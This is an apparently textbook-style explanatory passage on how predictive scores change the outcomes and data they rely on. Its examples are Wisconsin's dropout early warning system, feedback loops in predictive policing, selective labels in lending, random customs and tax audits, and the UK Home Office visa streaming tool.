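High-risk pupils were already more likely to drop out, so their lower graduation rate doesn't show whether the label helped or harmed them. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing only pupils very close to the cut-off, on either side of it. A pupil whose score plus margin comes to 78.4 gets the high-risk label, and a pupil at 78.6 gets the moderate one. The two pupils are otherwise nearly alike, and a few days' absence could have reversed their labels. If the label makes no difference, the graduation rate should rise smoothly with the score through the cut-off. If it brings useful help, the rate just below the cut-off should be higher than the trend suggests.

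In symbols, the effect is

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

where Y(high) and Y(moderate) are 1 if the pupil would graduate on time under that label and 0 if not, and *u* is the score plus the margin. Perdomo and colleagues estimated τ by fitting a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measuring the gap between the lines where they meet it.

The lines matter because graduation rates change with score even within a narrow band. Suppose the graduation rate rises by one percentage point for each point of score, and the high-risk label adds 5 percentage points. Pupils in the one-point band just below the cut-off score one point lower on average than those in the band just above. Comparing the two bands directly would give a benefit of 4 percentage points, while the lines would give the full 5.

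The method would fail if schools could move chosen pupils across the cut-off. The researchers found no clustering of scores on either side, and pupils just above and just below had similar attendance, family income and ethnicity. They included only districts that logged on to the website at least once a year.

| Change of label | Distance from cut-off | Pupils | Effect on graduation, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
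|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Up to 0.5 points | 952 | 5.7 (−4 to 15.5) |
| Moderate to high | Up to 1 point | 1,888 | 4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |
| Moderate to high | Up to 2 points | 3,461 | 2.4 (−2.5 to 7.3) |
| Low to moderate | Up to 1 point | 2,746 | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

The main estimate is 4.8 points, which would be a large benefit, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But if the label had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, the study would have needed roughly four times as many pupils this close to the cut-off.

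Perdomo and colleagues say their conclusions hold whichever band they use. All the intervals do include zero, but the estimate halves when the band is twice as wide, so 4.8 is uncertain even as a best guess. The estimates were lower for girls, non-White pupils and pupils from low-income families, and almost exactly zero for girls. These groups are too small to show whether the label worked better for some pupils than for others.

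### Away from the cut-off

The estimate applies to pupils with scores of about 75. A pupil with a score of 40 might gain much more from a counsellor's attention, or might need more help than a counsellor can give, and we can't tell which from the study. If every high-risk pupil's chance of graduating on time rose by 4.8 percentage points, about 340 more pupils in a year group of 65,000 would do so, raising the state's graduation rate by about half a percentage point.

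The comparison is also between two labels, so it doesn't measure the effect of having the system. A counsellor who ignored the labels and worked from the scores would treat pupils at 75 and 76 alike, and the system might then help both without producing a jump at the cut-off. The department also let schools set their own thresholds, and in a school that used 70, any jump would be at 70.

The gap could also be too large. If a counsellor takes an hour from a pupil just above the cut-off and gives it to one just below, the gap includes both the first pupil's loss and the second pupil's gain. The same problem arises when the grants office moves one application forward in its queue.

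It is also unclear how many schools were using the labels at the time, because the log-in records begin in 2018, after at least three of the four year groups had finished ninth grade. Some districts in the analysis may not have looked at the scores when these pupils arrived.

A second test looked for any influence of the scores on graduation, not just a jump at the cut-off. If the scores had an influence, a model given both the scores and the facts behind them should predict graduation better than a model given only the facts. The two models did equally well, with AUCs of 0.863 and 0.862. This is weak evidence that the scores had no influence, because the test works only if pupils with the same facts got different scores, and only the yearly retraining produced such differences.

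Retraining could also have undone some of the benefit, as with the hospital admissions model. If the label led some pupils to graduate, a model retrained on their records would give similar pupils higher scores, and those pupils might then lose the label and the help. In Wisconsin this would have happened slowly, because each model learned from five cohorts, the most recent of which had left eighth grade about five years earlier.

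### Ranking schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools need individual scores. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test results, spending and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% each model scored lowest. In that group, 61% graduated on time under the model that used all the records, and 68% under the model that used only school and district facts.

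Adding facts about individual pupils raised the AUC by 0.08, a real improvement in sorting, but the researchers argue that it makes no difference to how many pupils graduate. The lists made with and without those facts each have about 4,400 pupils. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping the pupils on either list produces about 220 extra graduates.

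That conclusion assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that help allows one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time to succeed. The individual list has about 1,700 of these pupils and the school-based list about 1,400, so using the individual list would lead to about 215 extra graduates, compared with about 175 for the school-based list. The study has no data to show which assumption is closer to the truth. Pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test results, so they might be easier to help.

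School-based targeting works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Money for those schools could pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be provided to pupils individually. The researchers warn that the result may not apply in places with a different make-up, such as New York City.

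Individual scores have a clear advantage inside a school. If a counsellor has 400 new ninth-graders and time for only 40, a model that gives them all the same score doesn't help the counsellor choose. School-based targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools. In the test group, one in ten pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but was not on the school-based list. An individual record can also suggest what to do. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* gives the example of a high-risk pupil with poor attendance, for whom the school can choose a programme to improve it.

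Scores can also cost little and identify at-risk pupils early. According to *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a paper on the design of the Wisconsin model, the model needed only data that schools already had to report. Most dropouts leave in the last two years of high school, but the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* says the signs usually appear in the middle grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says that a model may find patterns that staff miss, and that small districts can use data from larger ones.

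Early warning systems also have some experimental support. In a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, they slightly reduced chronic absence within a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* also cites the trial as evidence of fewer failed courses, but Perdomo and colleagues say it found no effect on anything except absence. One year was too short to show whether more pupils graduated.

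Some of the people the system scored objected to it. Mia Townsend, who went to school on the north side of Milwaukee, said in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state should use the data to improve schools like hers instead of labelling children "high risk". She was also shocked that the model used race. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told The Markup (September 2023) that doubts about whether the label helped pupils were alarming because the system took race into account.

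The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It gave no reason, but said it was evaluating the future of its early warning systems and told districts to use local data. The notice was still on its website in August 2026. Pupils who started high school in autumn 2024 are due to graduate in 2028, so it is too early to know how the withdrawal affected graduation rates.

### Waiting for a better ranking

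A school that waits to rank its pupils can collect more attendance records and test results, and so predict each pupil's chance of graduating more accurately. But the pupils at highest risk may leave in the meantime. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, show that the ranking of those who remain can get worse even as every individual prediction gets better.

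In an invented example, a school has 200 pupils with a 50% chance of leaving each year, 400 with a 10% chance and 400 with a 5% chance. The first group is easy to spot, so a ranking puts a pupil from that group and a pupil from another group in the wrong order only 5% of the time. For a pupil from the 10% group and one from the 5% group, the error rate is 40%. Two years later the school has better data, and these error rates have fallen to 2% and 35%.

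| | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a 50% / 10% / 5% yearly risk | 200 / 400 / 400 | 50 / 324 / 361 |
| Pairs that are easy to order | 160,000 | 34,250 |
| Pairs that are hard to order | 160,000 | 116,964 |
| Share of pairs in the wrong order | 22.5% | 27.5% |

Most of the easy comparisons have gone because most of the highest-risk pupils have left. In the paper's model, the ranking can improve at the next step only if

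Var(p) / (1 − E[p])² − (a term that shrinks like 1/√t) < C / t

Here *p* is a person's chance of leaving at each step, *t* is the number of steps so far, and C is a constant. The left side is the loss from the changing population, which is larger when people's risks are more unequal. The right side is the gain from another observation, which shrinks as observations accumulate.

Shirali and colleagues also work out when a planner should spend a fixed budget if the help always works. They conclude that the best time is rarely later than halfway through the period, and is earlier when risks are more unequal or the budget is larger. However, their formula for the latest useful time is half the period plus an extra term, which is at least 8 steps when the budget covers 11% of pupils. If a school makes one decision a year over 12 years, the limit is at least 14 years, so it excludes none of the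 12. The formula narrows the choice only when there are many steps, such as 48 months of high school, where the limit could be as low as month 32.

The support for acting early therefore comes more from their simulations, which used dropout risks estimated from a national study of American pupils that began in 1988. In the simulations, the best time to spend came earlier when the budget was larger or inequality was greater. The model assumes that each person's risk stays the same over time, and nobody has tested its recommendations in a school. Most Wisconsin dropouts leave in the last two years of school, so waiting from sixth to ninth grade would remove few pupils from the ranking. Waiting until eleventh grade could remove many more, and help might come too late for some who remained.

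### More places or better predictions

With money to spend, an agency can improve its predictions or review more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two using V, the share of the people in greatest need whom the agency reviews. Their "prediction-access ratio" is:

(gain in V from reviewing a further share Δ of the population) / (gain in V from raising R² by Δ)

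R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If the ratio is 2, reviewing more people is a better use of money than improving the predictions, unless it costs more than twice as much.

They prove that the ratio is at least 1 for small changes when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can review no more people than are in need. The proof assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve and that between 3% and 50% of people are in need. Better prediction helps most when R² is near 0 or near 1. When it is near 0, even a crude score is a big improvement on picking people at random. When it is near 1 and there are just enough places for everyone in need, a small improvement removes the last mistakes.

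They checked this with German records of about 554,000 spells of unemployment, about 15% of which lasted more than a year. Their model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. Reviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of these long spells, and reviewing 25% would find 56%. To find three-quarters of them, the agency would have to review about 40% of jobseekers. A simpler model, a decision tree with at most four questions per person, found only 1% to 8% fewer cases than the full model, depending on how many people the agency reviewed. An agency could print the decision tree on one sheet of paper and spend the money saved on caseworkers.

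The ratio treats a ten-point rise in R² as comparable to reviewing another 10% of people, but an agency can hire more staff, while a model that explains 25% of the variation may not be possible with its data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave costs out of the ratio because they vary by setting, so each agency has to add its own. V also counts everyone an agency finds, whether or not it helps them. In Wisconsin the scores already identified at-risk pupils fairly well, and Perdomo and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of reliably effective help. Until schools have that help, reviewing more pupils may do little for graduation, just as faster X-ray reports did little for cancer diagnosis.

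## Inspections and police patrols: learning only from places that were checked

Wisconsin eventually found out whether each pupil graduated, whatever the pupil's label, but an inspectorate finds out whether a place broke the rules only if someone inspects it. Its records therefore have selective labels, like those of a bank that lends only to applicants with good scores. When inspectors use a score to choose which places to visit, that choice also determines what data is available for building the next score.

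Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants and enough inspectors to visit 100 of them a month. A model estimates each restaurant's chance of passing, and the inspectors visit the 100 with the lowest scores. The city's 200 cafés all score 0.95, so nobody visits them. If standards then slip and 30% of the cafés would fail an inspection, the records still contain no failed café, so retraining the model doesn't change their scores.

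In symbols, with f(x) as the score and τ as the cut-off:

O = 1 (inspect) if f(x) < τ, and 0 (do not inspect) otherwise

The city sees the outcome, Y, only when O = 1. For a lender the inequality is reversed, because lenders accept applicants with high scores. Both sets of records can be accurate for every case they include and still be misleading about the rest. This can happen without any performative effect, since the cafés' standards would have slipped even without the model.

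### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer and two districts. An urn holds one ball for every incident on record, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. With probability λ, the officer finds an incident there and adds another ball of the same colour. The district with more recorded incidents is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and new incidents are recorded only in the district patrolled that day.

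If λ is the same in both districts, half the patrols should go to each. But the long-run share that goes to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the numbers of balls at the start:

long-run share of patrols in A ~ Beta(n_A, n_B)

With one ball of each colour, this distribution is flat, so the share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After one find, the urn holds two balls of one colour and one of the other, so the leading colour has a two-thirds chance of providing the next find. After two finds, the possible splits are 3 to 1, 2 to 2 and 1 to 3, each with a probability of one third, and all possible splits remain equally likely after every later find. A higher λ only makes the finds come faster.

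A longer record at the start leaves less room for luck:

| Incidents on record at the start, A and B | Long-run share of patrols in A (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 10 and 10 | 29% to 71% |
| 100 and 100 | 43% to 57% |
| 60 and 40 | 50% to 69% |

However, it doesn't correct a biased start. Suppose districts A and B have equal incident rates, but A has 60 incidents on record and B has 40 because officers used to visit A more often. On average, A will still get 60% of the patrols in the long run. An officer who chose the district by tossing a coin each day would eventually learn that the rates are equal.

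If the rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% rate in district A and 11% in district B. Their goal is to share patrols in proportion to crime, which here means about 48% for A and 52% for B. But each visit to B adds slightly more to the record than a visit to A, so B's share of both the records and the patrols keeps growing.

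With rates this close, the process is extremely slow. If both districts start with n₀ incidents on record, their records grow roughly according to

n_A / n₀ = (n_B / n₀)^(λ_A/λ_B)

If A and B each started with 100 recorded incidents, B would need about 200,000 before it had twice as many as A. At one visit a day, that would take nearly 8,000 years. With rates of 10% and 20%, the records would reach the correct ratio of two to one after about seven years and then exceed it. A biased starting record or a large difference in rates is therefore a more realistic danger than a difference of one percentage point.

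If the police only want to find as many incidents as possible, they should send every patrol to the district with the higher rate. But they would then stop learning about the other district, so they wouldn't notice if its rate rose.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the finds. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department ignores 90% of the incidents that officers find there. It ignores only 10% of those they find in B. Suppose officers make 1,000 visits and find an incident on 20% of them in both districts:

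| | Visits | Finds | Share kept | Finds added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 900 | 180 | 10% | 18 |
| District B | 100 | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The additions to the record now match the true rates, and so does the long-run split of patrols. The department could instead keep every find and divide each district's total by its share of the patrols, which gives 180 / 0.9 = 200 for A and 20 / 0.1 = 200 for B. But each find in B then counts as ten, so a few lucky or unlucky visits there would change the estimate a lot. Neither method works for a district that gets no patrols, because it has no finds to keep or weight.

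Police also learn about crimes from the public, and those reports don't depend on where officers patrol. With reports in the urn, the share of patrols in A settles at the value of *x* that satisfies

x = (w_d d_A x + w_r r_A) / (w_d d_A x + w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r (r_A + r_B))

Here d_A and d_B are the rates at which patrols find incidents, r_A and r_B are the rates at which the public report them, and w_d and w_r are the weights of the two sources. The right-hand side is A's share of the new records, which must equal its share of the patrols for the split to stay the same.

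Suppose patrol finds and reports both reflect the true crime rates and have equal weight. With rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, A gets 46.4% of the patrols when it should get 47.6%, so the reports almost remove the problem. With rates of 10% and 30%, A gets 17.7% when it should get 25%. Ensign and colleagues can correct the remaining error by discarding patrol finds but not reports, but they acknowledge that their method may fail if reports don't reflect true crime rates. If people in one district report half as large a share of crimes as people in the other, adjusting for patrols won't reveal the difference.

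### The Oakland simulation

The urn model builds on a simulation of predictive policing in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey, applied to a synthetic population that matched the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them.

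Lum and Isaac ran these records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm is adapted from earthquake models. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area, and the increase fades with time, like the risk of aftershocks. For each day of 2011, the simulation assigned extra policing to the areas with the highest predicted rates. This would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

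That disparity came from the old records, without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in each area the algorithm flagged, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted rates in the flagged areas then rose further and further above those elsewhere. The simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but not how much extra crime they would find.

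One objection is that many police records come from reports by the public. Lum and Isaac acknowledge this in the article, and add that differences in reporting may be a larger source of bias than patrols. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the records included incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, and that public reports can be just as unrepresentative as what patrols find. This is a good defence of the claim that the data are biased, but a weaker one of the claim that the bias reinforces itself, because a neighbourhood that reports more crime doesn't necessarily report still more when extra officers arrive.

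The strength of the feedback therefore depends on the type of crime. Officers discover many drug offences by looking for them, whereas the owner of a stolen car will usually report it wherever the patrols are. PredPol told Mic that it didn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with health surveys. Their simulation probably overstates the feedback for thefts that victims report.

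The study also didn't use predictions from a working police department, as The Markup (2021) points out. Two years after the study, PredPol's founders reported that in Los Angeles, the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts predicted the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts on that measure, but it doesn't show that either was unbiased, since analysts often work from the same police records.

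Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data to test their correction. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. In an urn model that learned only from patrol finds and gradually dropped old ones, the first area was receiving every patrol within 1,000 simulated days. With the correction, its share appeared to settle at 61%.

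They also tried the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering the incidents it received, without changing the algorithm itself. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, and adding public reports didn't fully solve the problem. The corrected predictions still fluctuated, but around the right split.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

The urn keeps a simple count for each district, but most scores come from models that apply what they learn about one kind of case to others. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining such a model only on accepted cases can move it as far as possible from the correct model, even if the score changes nobody's behaviour.

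Their example has two kinds of applicant, which can be thought of as applicants for a loan. One kind, *x* = 1, makes up 10% of applicants, and the other, *x* = −1, makes up 90%. All of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a limit B, and it predicts a chance of repayment of

σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The predictions for the two groups always add up to 100%. At θ = 0 both are 50%, and at θ = 3 they are about 95% for the smaller group and 5% for the larger one. The lender accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%.

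If the lender could see every outcome, the best value would be θ = 0, because any higher value makes the predictions worse for 90% of applicants. But a lender that starts with any θ above 0 accepts only the smaller group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining raises their predicted chance of repaying as far as it can, and θ jumps to B. θ then stays at B, and the lender keeps refusing the other 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

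The result is so extreme partly because the model can't assign both groups a high chance of repayment. All the accepted applicants repaid, so a model that could also learn an overall repayment rate might correctly predict that everyone else would too. In practice, though, rejected applicants may be riskier, and the lender can't tell from its records whether they are.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does know, and preparing for the worst about their outcomes. Suppose the lender can say that an applicant's true chance of repayment is between *l* and *u*. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant repays, ℓ₀ its loss if the applicant doesn't, and Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. The worst-case loss is

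ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

This is a smooth upper limit on the expected loss for any probability between *l* and *u*. Each retraining minimises the ordinary loss on accepted applicants plus this worst-case loss on rejected ones.

In the two-group example, the method helps even if the lender knows nothing about the rejected group and must use *l* = 0 and *u* = 1. Retraining then gives θ ≈ 0.11, however large B is, so the predictions are about 53% and 47%, close to the correct 50% for both groups. But 47% is below the cut-off, so the lender still refuses the same 90% of applicants. A model can be close to the right one and still lead to the wrong decision for most people if their scores are near the cut-off.

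Better information about rejected applicants narrows the range from *l* to *u*. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and that the chance changes by at most a constant, L, for each unit of difference in their features. If L is 0.15 and an accepted applicant has a 60% chance, a rejected applicant one unit away must have a chance between 45% and 75%. Comparisons with several accepted applicants can narrow the range further.

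If retraining with every outcome visible would meet the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues, the worst-case method eventually stays within this distance of the stable model:

κ / (1 − εβ/γ)

Here κ is the largest possible gap in one round between the worst-case update and the update with every outcome visible. The limit on this gap is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects. The proof doesn't show that the method settles on any single model. It also relies on the earlier assumption that the data respond smoothly to the model, which a sharp cut-off can break.

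In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending, the method came closer to the stable model than any of the alternatives tested, including retraining on accepted applicants alone. The average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 16% to 24%. The researchers gave the method the correct value of L, but setting L up to 50% too high or too low made no visible difference to the model's final loss. These results are encouraging, though they come from one simulated market.

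A real lender can't learn L from accepted applicants alone, because repayment could change suddenly just below the cut-off and their records wouldn't show it. In another experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated L from a small set of applicants whom the lender accepted at random.

### Sending some checks elsewhere

An inspectorate can get the same kind of information by visiting some places that its score would skip. In the restaurant example, suppose the city chooses 10 of its 100 monthly visits at random from the 900 restaurants outside the bottom 100. About two of the 10 would be to cafés. After three months, inspectors would have visited six or seven cafés and found about two failures, although the scores had predicted only one in every 20 visits, so the city would have a good reason to check more cafés.

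*Beyond Ads* (2021), a review of learning methods for public agencies, distinguishes between inspecting the buildings most in need and building the most accurate model with as few inspections as possible. Most agencies want some of both. For insurance fraud, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims to investigate by a lottery that usually picks the most suspicious ones but gives even the least suspicious a small chance.

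Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, measured what customs offices gain and lose by making some checks at random. They had several years of import records from three African countries where officers had inspected nearly every declaration, so they knew what any check would have found. They simulated an office that could inspect only 10% of goods and retrained its model every week on the results. They compared a version in which the model chose every check with one in which it chose 90% and the rest were random.

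| | Model chose every check | 10% of checks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Country M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Country N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Country T | 15.6% | 56.7% |
| Synthetic data | 30.3% | 29.1% |

The percentages show the extra duty the office collected as a share of the most it could have collected from the same number of checks. Random checks cost little because they affect only about 1% of total revenue and replace checks on the least suspicious goods the model would have picked. They lowered revenue slightly on the synthetic data. In countries M and N they raised it by 1 or 2 percentage points, which is too little to be sure of from one simulation of each country.

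The large gain came in country T, where trade changed quickly. Within a few years, a new country replaced the main sources of imports for one group of products. The office that relied entirely on its model kept inspecting a small set of familiar importers and did little better than an office that chose every check at random, which would have collected 11%. Random checks had a small effect in most conditions and a very large one when the model no longer predicted where the fraud was.

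Over more than two and a half years, one importer in country T made 59 declarations, eight of them fraudulent, and none was inspected. Under a mixed strategy, which added exploratory checks to the model's choices, one such check then caught a fraud, and the retrained model caught later ones. An office that followed only its model never caught this importer. Across country T, the goods chosen only by the mixed strategy's model were fraudulent 36% of the time and brought in an average of $1,882 each, compared with 6% and $138 for those chosen only by the office without exploratory checks.

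Kim and colleagues also tried aiming the exploratory checks at goods the model was unsure about, with some preference for variety and high expected revenue. This collected 57.6% in country T, compared with 56.7% for random checks, and the difference was similarly small in the other two countries. The difference was much larger when the office made only exploratory checks, as a new office with few records might. In country T, the targeted checks would have collected 50%, compared with 11% for random checks. For an office with a working model, the researchers recommend starting with simple random checks.

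The simulation could not include importers' reactions, because the declarations were already on file. Some fraudsters might learn which goods the model does not flag and switch to those goods, which would make random checks more valuable. The chance of a random check might also deter others, a benefit the revenue figures would not include.

### What random tax audits cost

Tax audits show a drawback of learning only from random checks. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it trains one of its main risk scores on these audits, not on those the score selects. This avoids selective labels but ignores everything the targeted audits reveal. The IRS also needs the random audits to estimate how much tax people under-report nationwide.

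Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used data from random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return. Their simulated agency could audit 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. It chose the 600 at random for the first two years and then followed one of several strategies.

| Choice of audits | Under-reported tax found | Bias in the national estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
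|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Model, with some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The model-only strategy found the most tax, so random audits did not pay for themselves, unlike in country T. Adding random audits cost $2.3 million, or about 5%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns vary so much that the model's own mistakes led it to select a wide range of them. They warn that this might not be enough in a larger population.

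The model-only strategy's national estimate had a bias of 16.4%. Making about a tenth of the audits random cut this to 6.1%. The researchers' own weighted lottery nearly eliminated the bias. It sorts returns into groups by predicted under-reporting and draws more often from the groups with higher predictions. Each return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can divide each result by that chance, as Ensign and colleagues do with patrols. If a return had a one-in-five chance of an audit, its result counts as five returns.

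Henderson and colleagues prefer the lottery because public agencies often need estimates that are right on average. But the lottery's estimates varied much more from one simulation to the next. Counting both bias and spread, a typical estimate was off by about 31% with the lottery, 19% with the model alone and 10% with the model and some random audits. An agency that needs one good estimate this year might therefore prefer the model with some random audits, while one that can average over many years has more reason to use the lottery.

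Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. When the agency chose every audit at random, 53% found less than $200, compared with 36.5% when the model chose them. When only some of the audits were random, 38.3% found less than $200, or about 11 more a year out of 600 than with the model alone.

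## UK visa applications: more scrutiny for those rated risky

From 2015 until August 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Officials spent the least time on green applications and the most on red ones. Because officials also decided whether to refuse an application, a red rating could help cause the refusal it predicted. A visa office also never learns whether the people it refused would have obeyed the rules.

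Most of the official evidence comes from two reports by David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration: *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) and *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020). The main allegations come from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity that challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on the fair use of technology. The Home Office withdrew the tool before a judge heard the case, so no court tested the allegations.

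### What went into a rating

Applicants filled in an online form and gave their fingerprints and documents to a visa centre. An assistant entered their details into the tool, which assigned a colour, and an entry clearance officer then decided whether to grant the visa.

The version Bolt described in 2017 was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions leading to a colour. Managers said they supplied it with data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. Staff also updated it using intelligence and feedback from the officers who made the decisions. The Home Office defined Red applications as those that appeared more likely to be refused because of the applicant's circumstances, so the tool was partly predicting what Home Office officials would decide.

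From early 2018 all applications went through a third version, a database that gave points for several kinds of information, according to Bolt's 2020 report:

- the applicant's nationality
- "immigration harm" that enforcement staff had recorded worldwide over the previous 12 months and linked to particular groups of applicants
- local risk profiles, which could include the applicant's occupation or sponsor
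- other facts, such as age, reason for travel and travel history

The points together determined the colour. The Home Office did not disclose how much each factor counted, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The post compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software improves itself by trial and error, but Bolt describes a points system that people adjusted.

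### What the colour changed

The most measurable difference was time. Each decision centre set a number of decisions that a trained officer should complete in a day, and the number depended on the colour. These were the targets for visit visas in Croydon, with the time per application in a working day of seven and a half hours:

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day, 2017 report | 75 | 35 | 25 |
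| Time for each | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Decisions a day, 2020 report | 54 | 27 | 22.5 |
| Time for each | 8 minutes | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |

Officers used the extra time on Amber and Red applications for what the Home Office called "enrichment", which could mean verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in Britain. They didn't always get that time. At one point in late 2016, officers in Istanbul each averaged 137 visit visa decisions a day, or just over three minutes per decision. In 2019, staff at all four centres that inspectors visited felt managers were reluctant to let them delay a decision to make further checks.

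The colour also affected who made the decision. Istanbul had a "Super Green" category for applications that needed little or no judgement, and it could give these to administrative officers, who were one grade below the usual decision-makers. In Sheffield, administrative officers decided Green and Amber applications from students and workers, while more senior staff decided the Red ones. New decision-makers in Croydon started with Green applications and gradually moved on to the others.

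Decisions that matched an application's colour rating were easier to make because officers had less to justify. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a Red application, but the rating created no such requirement for refusing one. They also needed approval to refuse a Green application, unless further checks or other information had counted against the applicant.

Croydon's officers made more than 3,600 decisions that went against the colour rating in January and February 2017, or about 18 per working day for each of the centre's five managers. In the first ten months of 2018, the managers reviewed 33,937 decisions of all kinds and overturned only 2% of them. If grants to Red-rated applicants were typical of these decisions, the approval rule probably discouraged officers from making them more because approval took time than because a manager might refuse.

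### Refusals by colour

Bolt published refusal rates for the visit visas that Croydon decided in those two months:

| Rating | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% |

Later figures were similar. In August 2019, officials told Bolt that they were granting 99.5% of Green and 55% of Red applications for African visitor visas. UK Human Rights Blog compares the 99.5% with Croydon's 2017 grant rate for Red applications, 48.59%, as if both figures came from the same cases. This makes the gap look slightly wider than it is in either source.

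The high refusal rate for Red applications is consistent with two explanations. The tool may have correctly identified weak applications that officers would have refused anyway. Or the rating itself may have led officers to refuse more applications, because they looked harder at Red ones, expected to find something and needed permission to approve them.

Extra time probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The refusal rate for Red applications was 14 times the rate for Green, but officers had only three times as long to read them. If an officer's chance of finding a problem rose in proportion to the time available, equally strong applications would have produced at most a threefold gap. However, a phone call can expose a false job that more reading wouldn't, and a suspicious officer can refuse on evidence they would otherwise accept.

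For settlement applications, from people who wanted to live in Britain, Croydon refused 37.5% of the Amber ones in the same two months but only 27.8% of the Red. The daily target for settlement was 12 decisions whatever the colour. Red applications therefore had a higher refusal rate than Amber only where the colour gave officers more time. This is only weak evidence that scrutiny mattered, because Bolt doesn't say how many applications the settlement percentages are based on, and settlement decisions depend more on specified documents.

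### Comparisons that could separate the two

The most direct test would hide the colour of a random share of Red applications and handle them as Green. If officers then refused 30% of them, compared with 51% of the other Red applications, the effect of the rating would be about 21 percentage points. The gap between that 30% and the 4% refusal rate for Green applications would show how well the tool had identified applications that officers would refuse even after a short look. A second group with the colour hidden but the full 18 minutes allowed would separate the effect of the label from that of the extra time.

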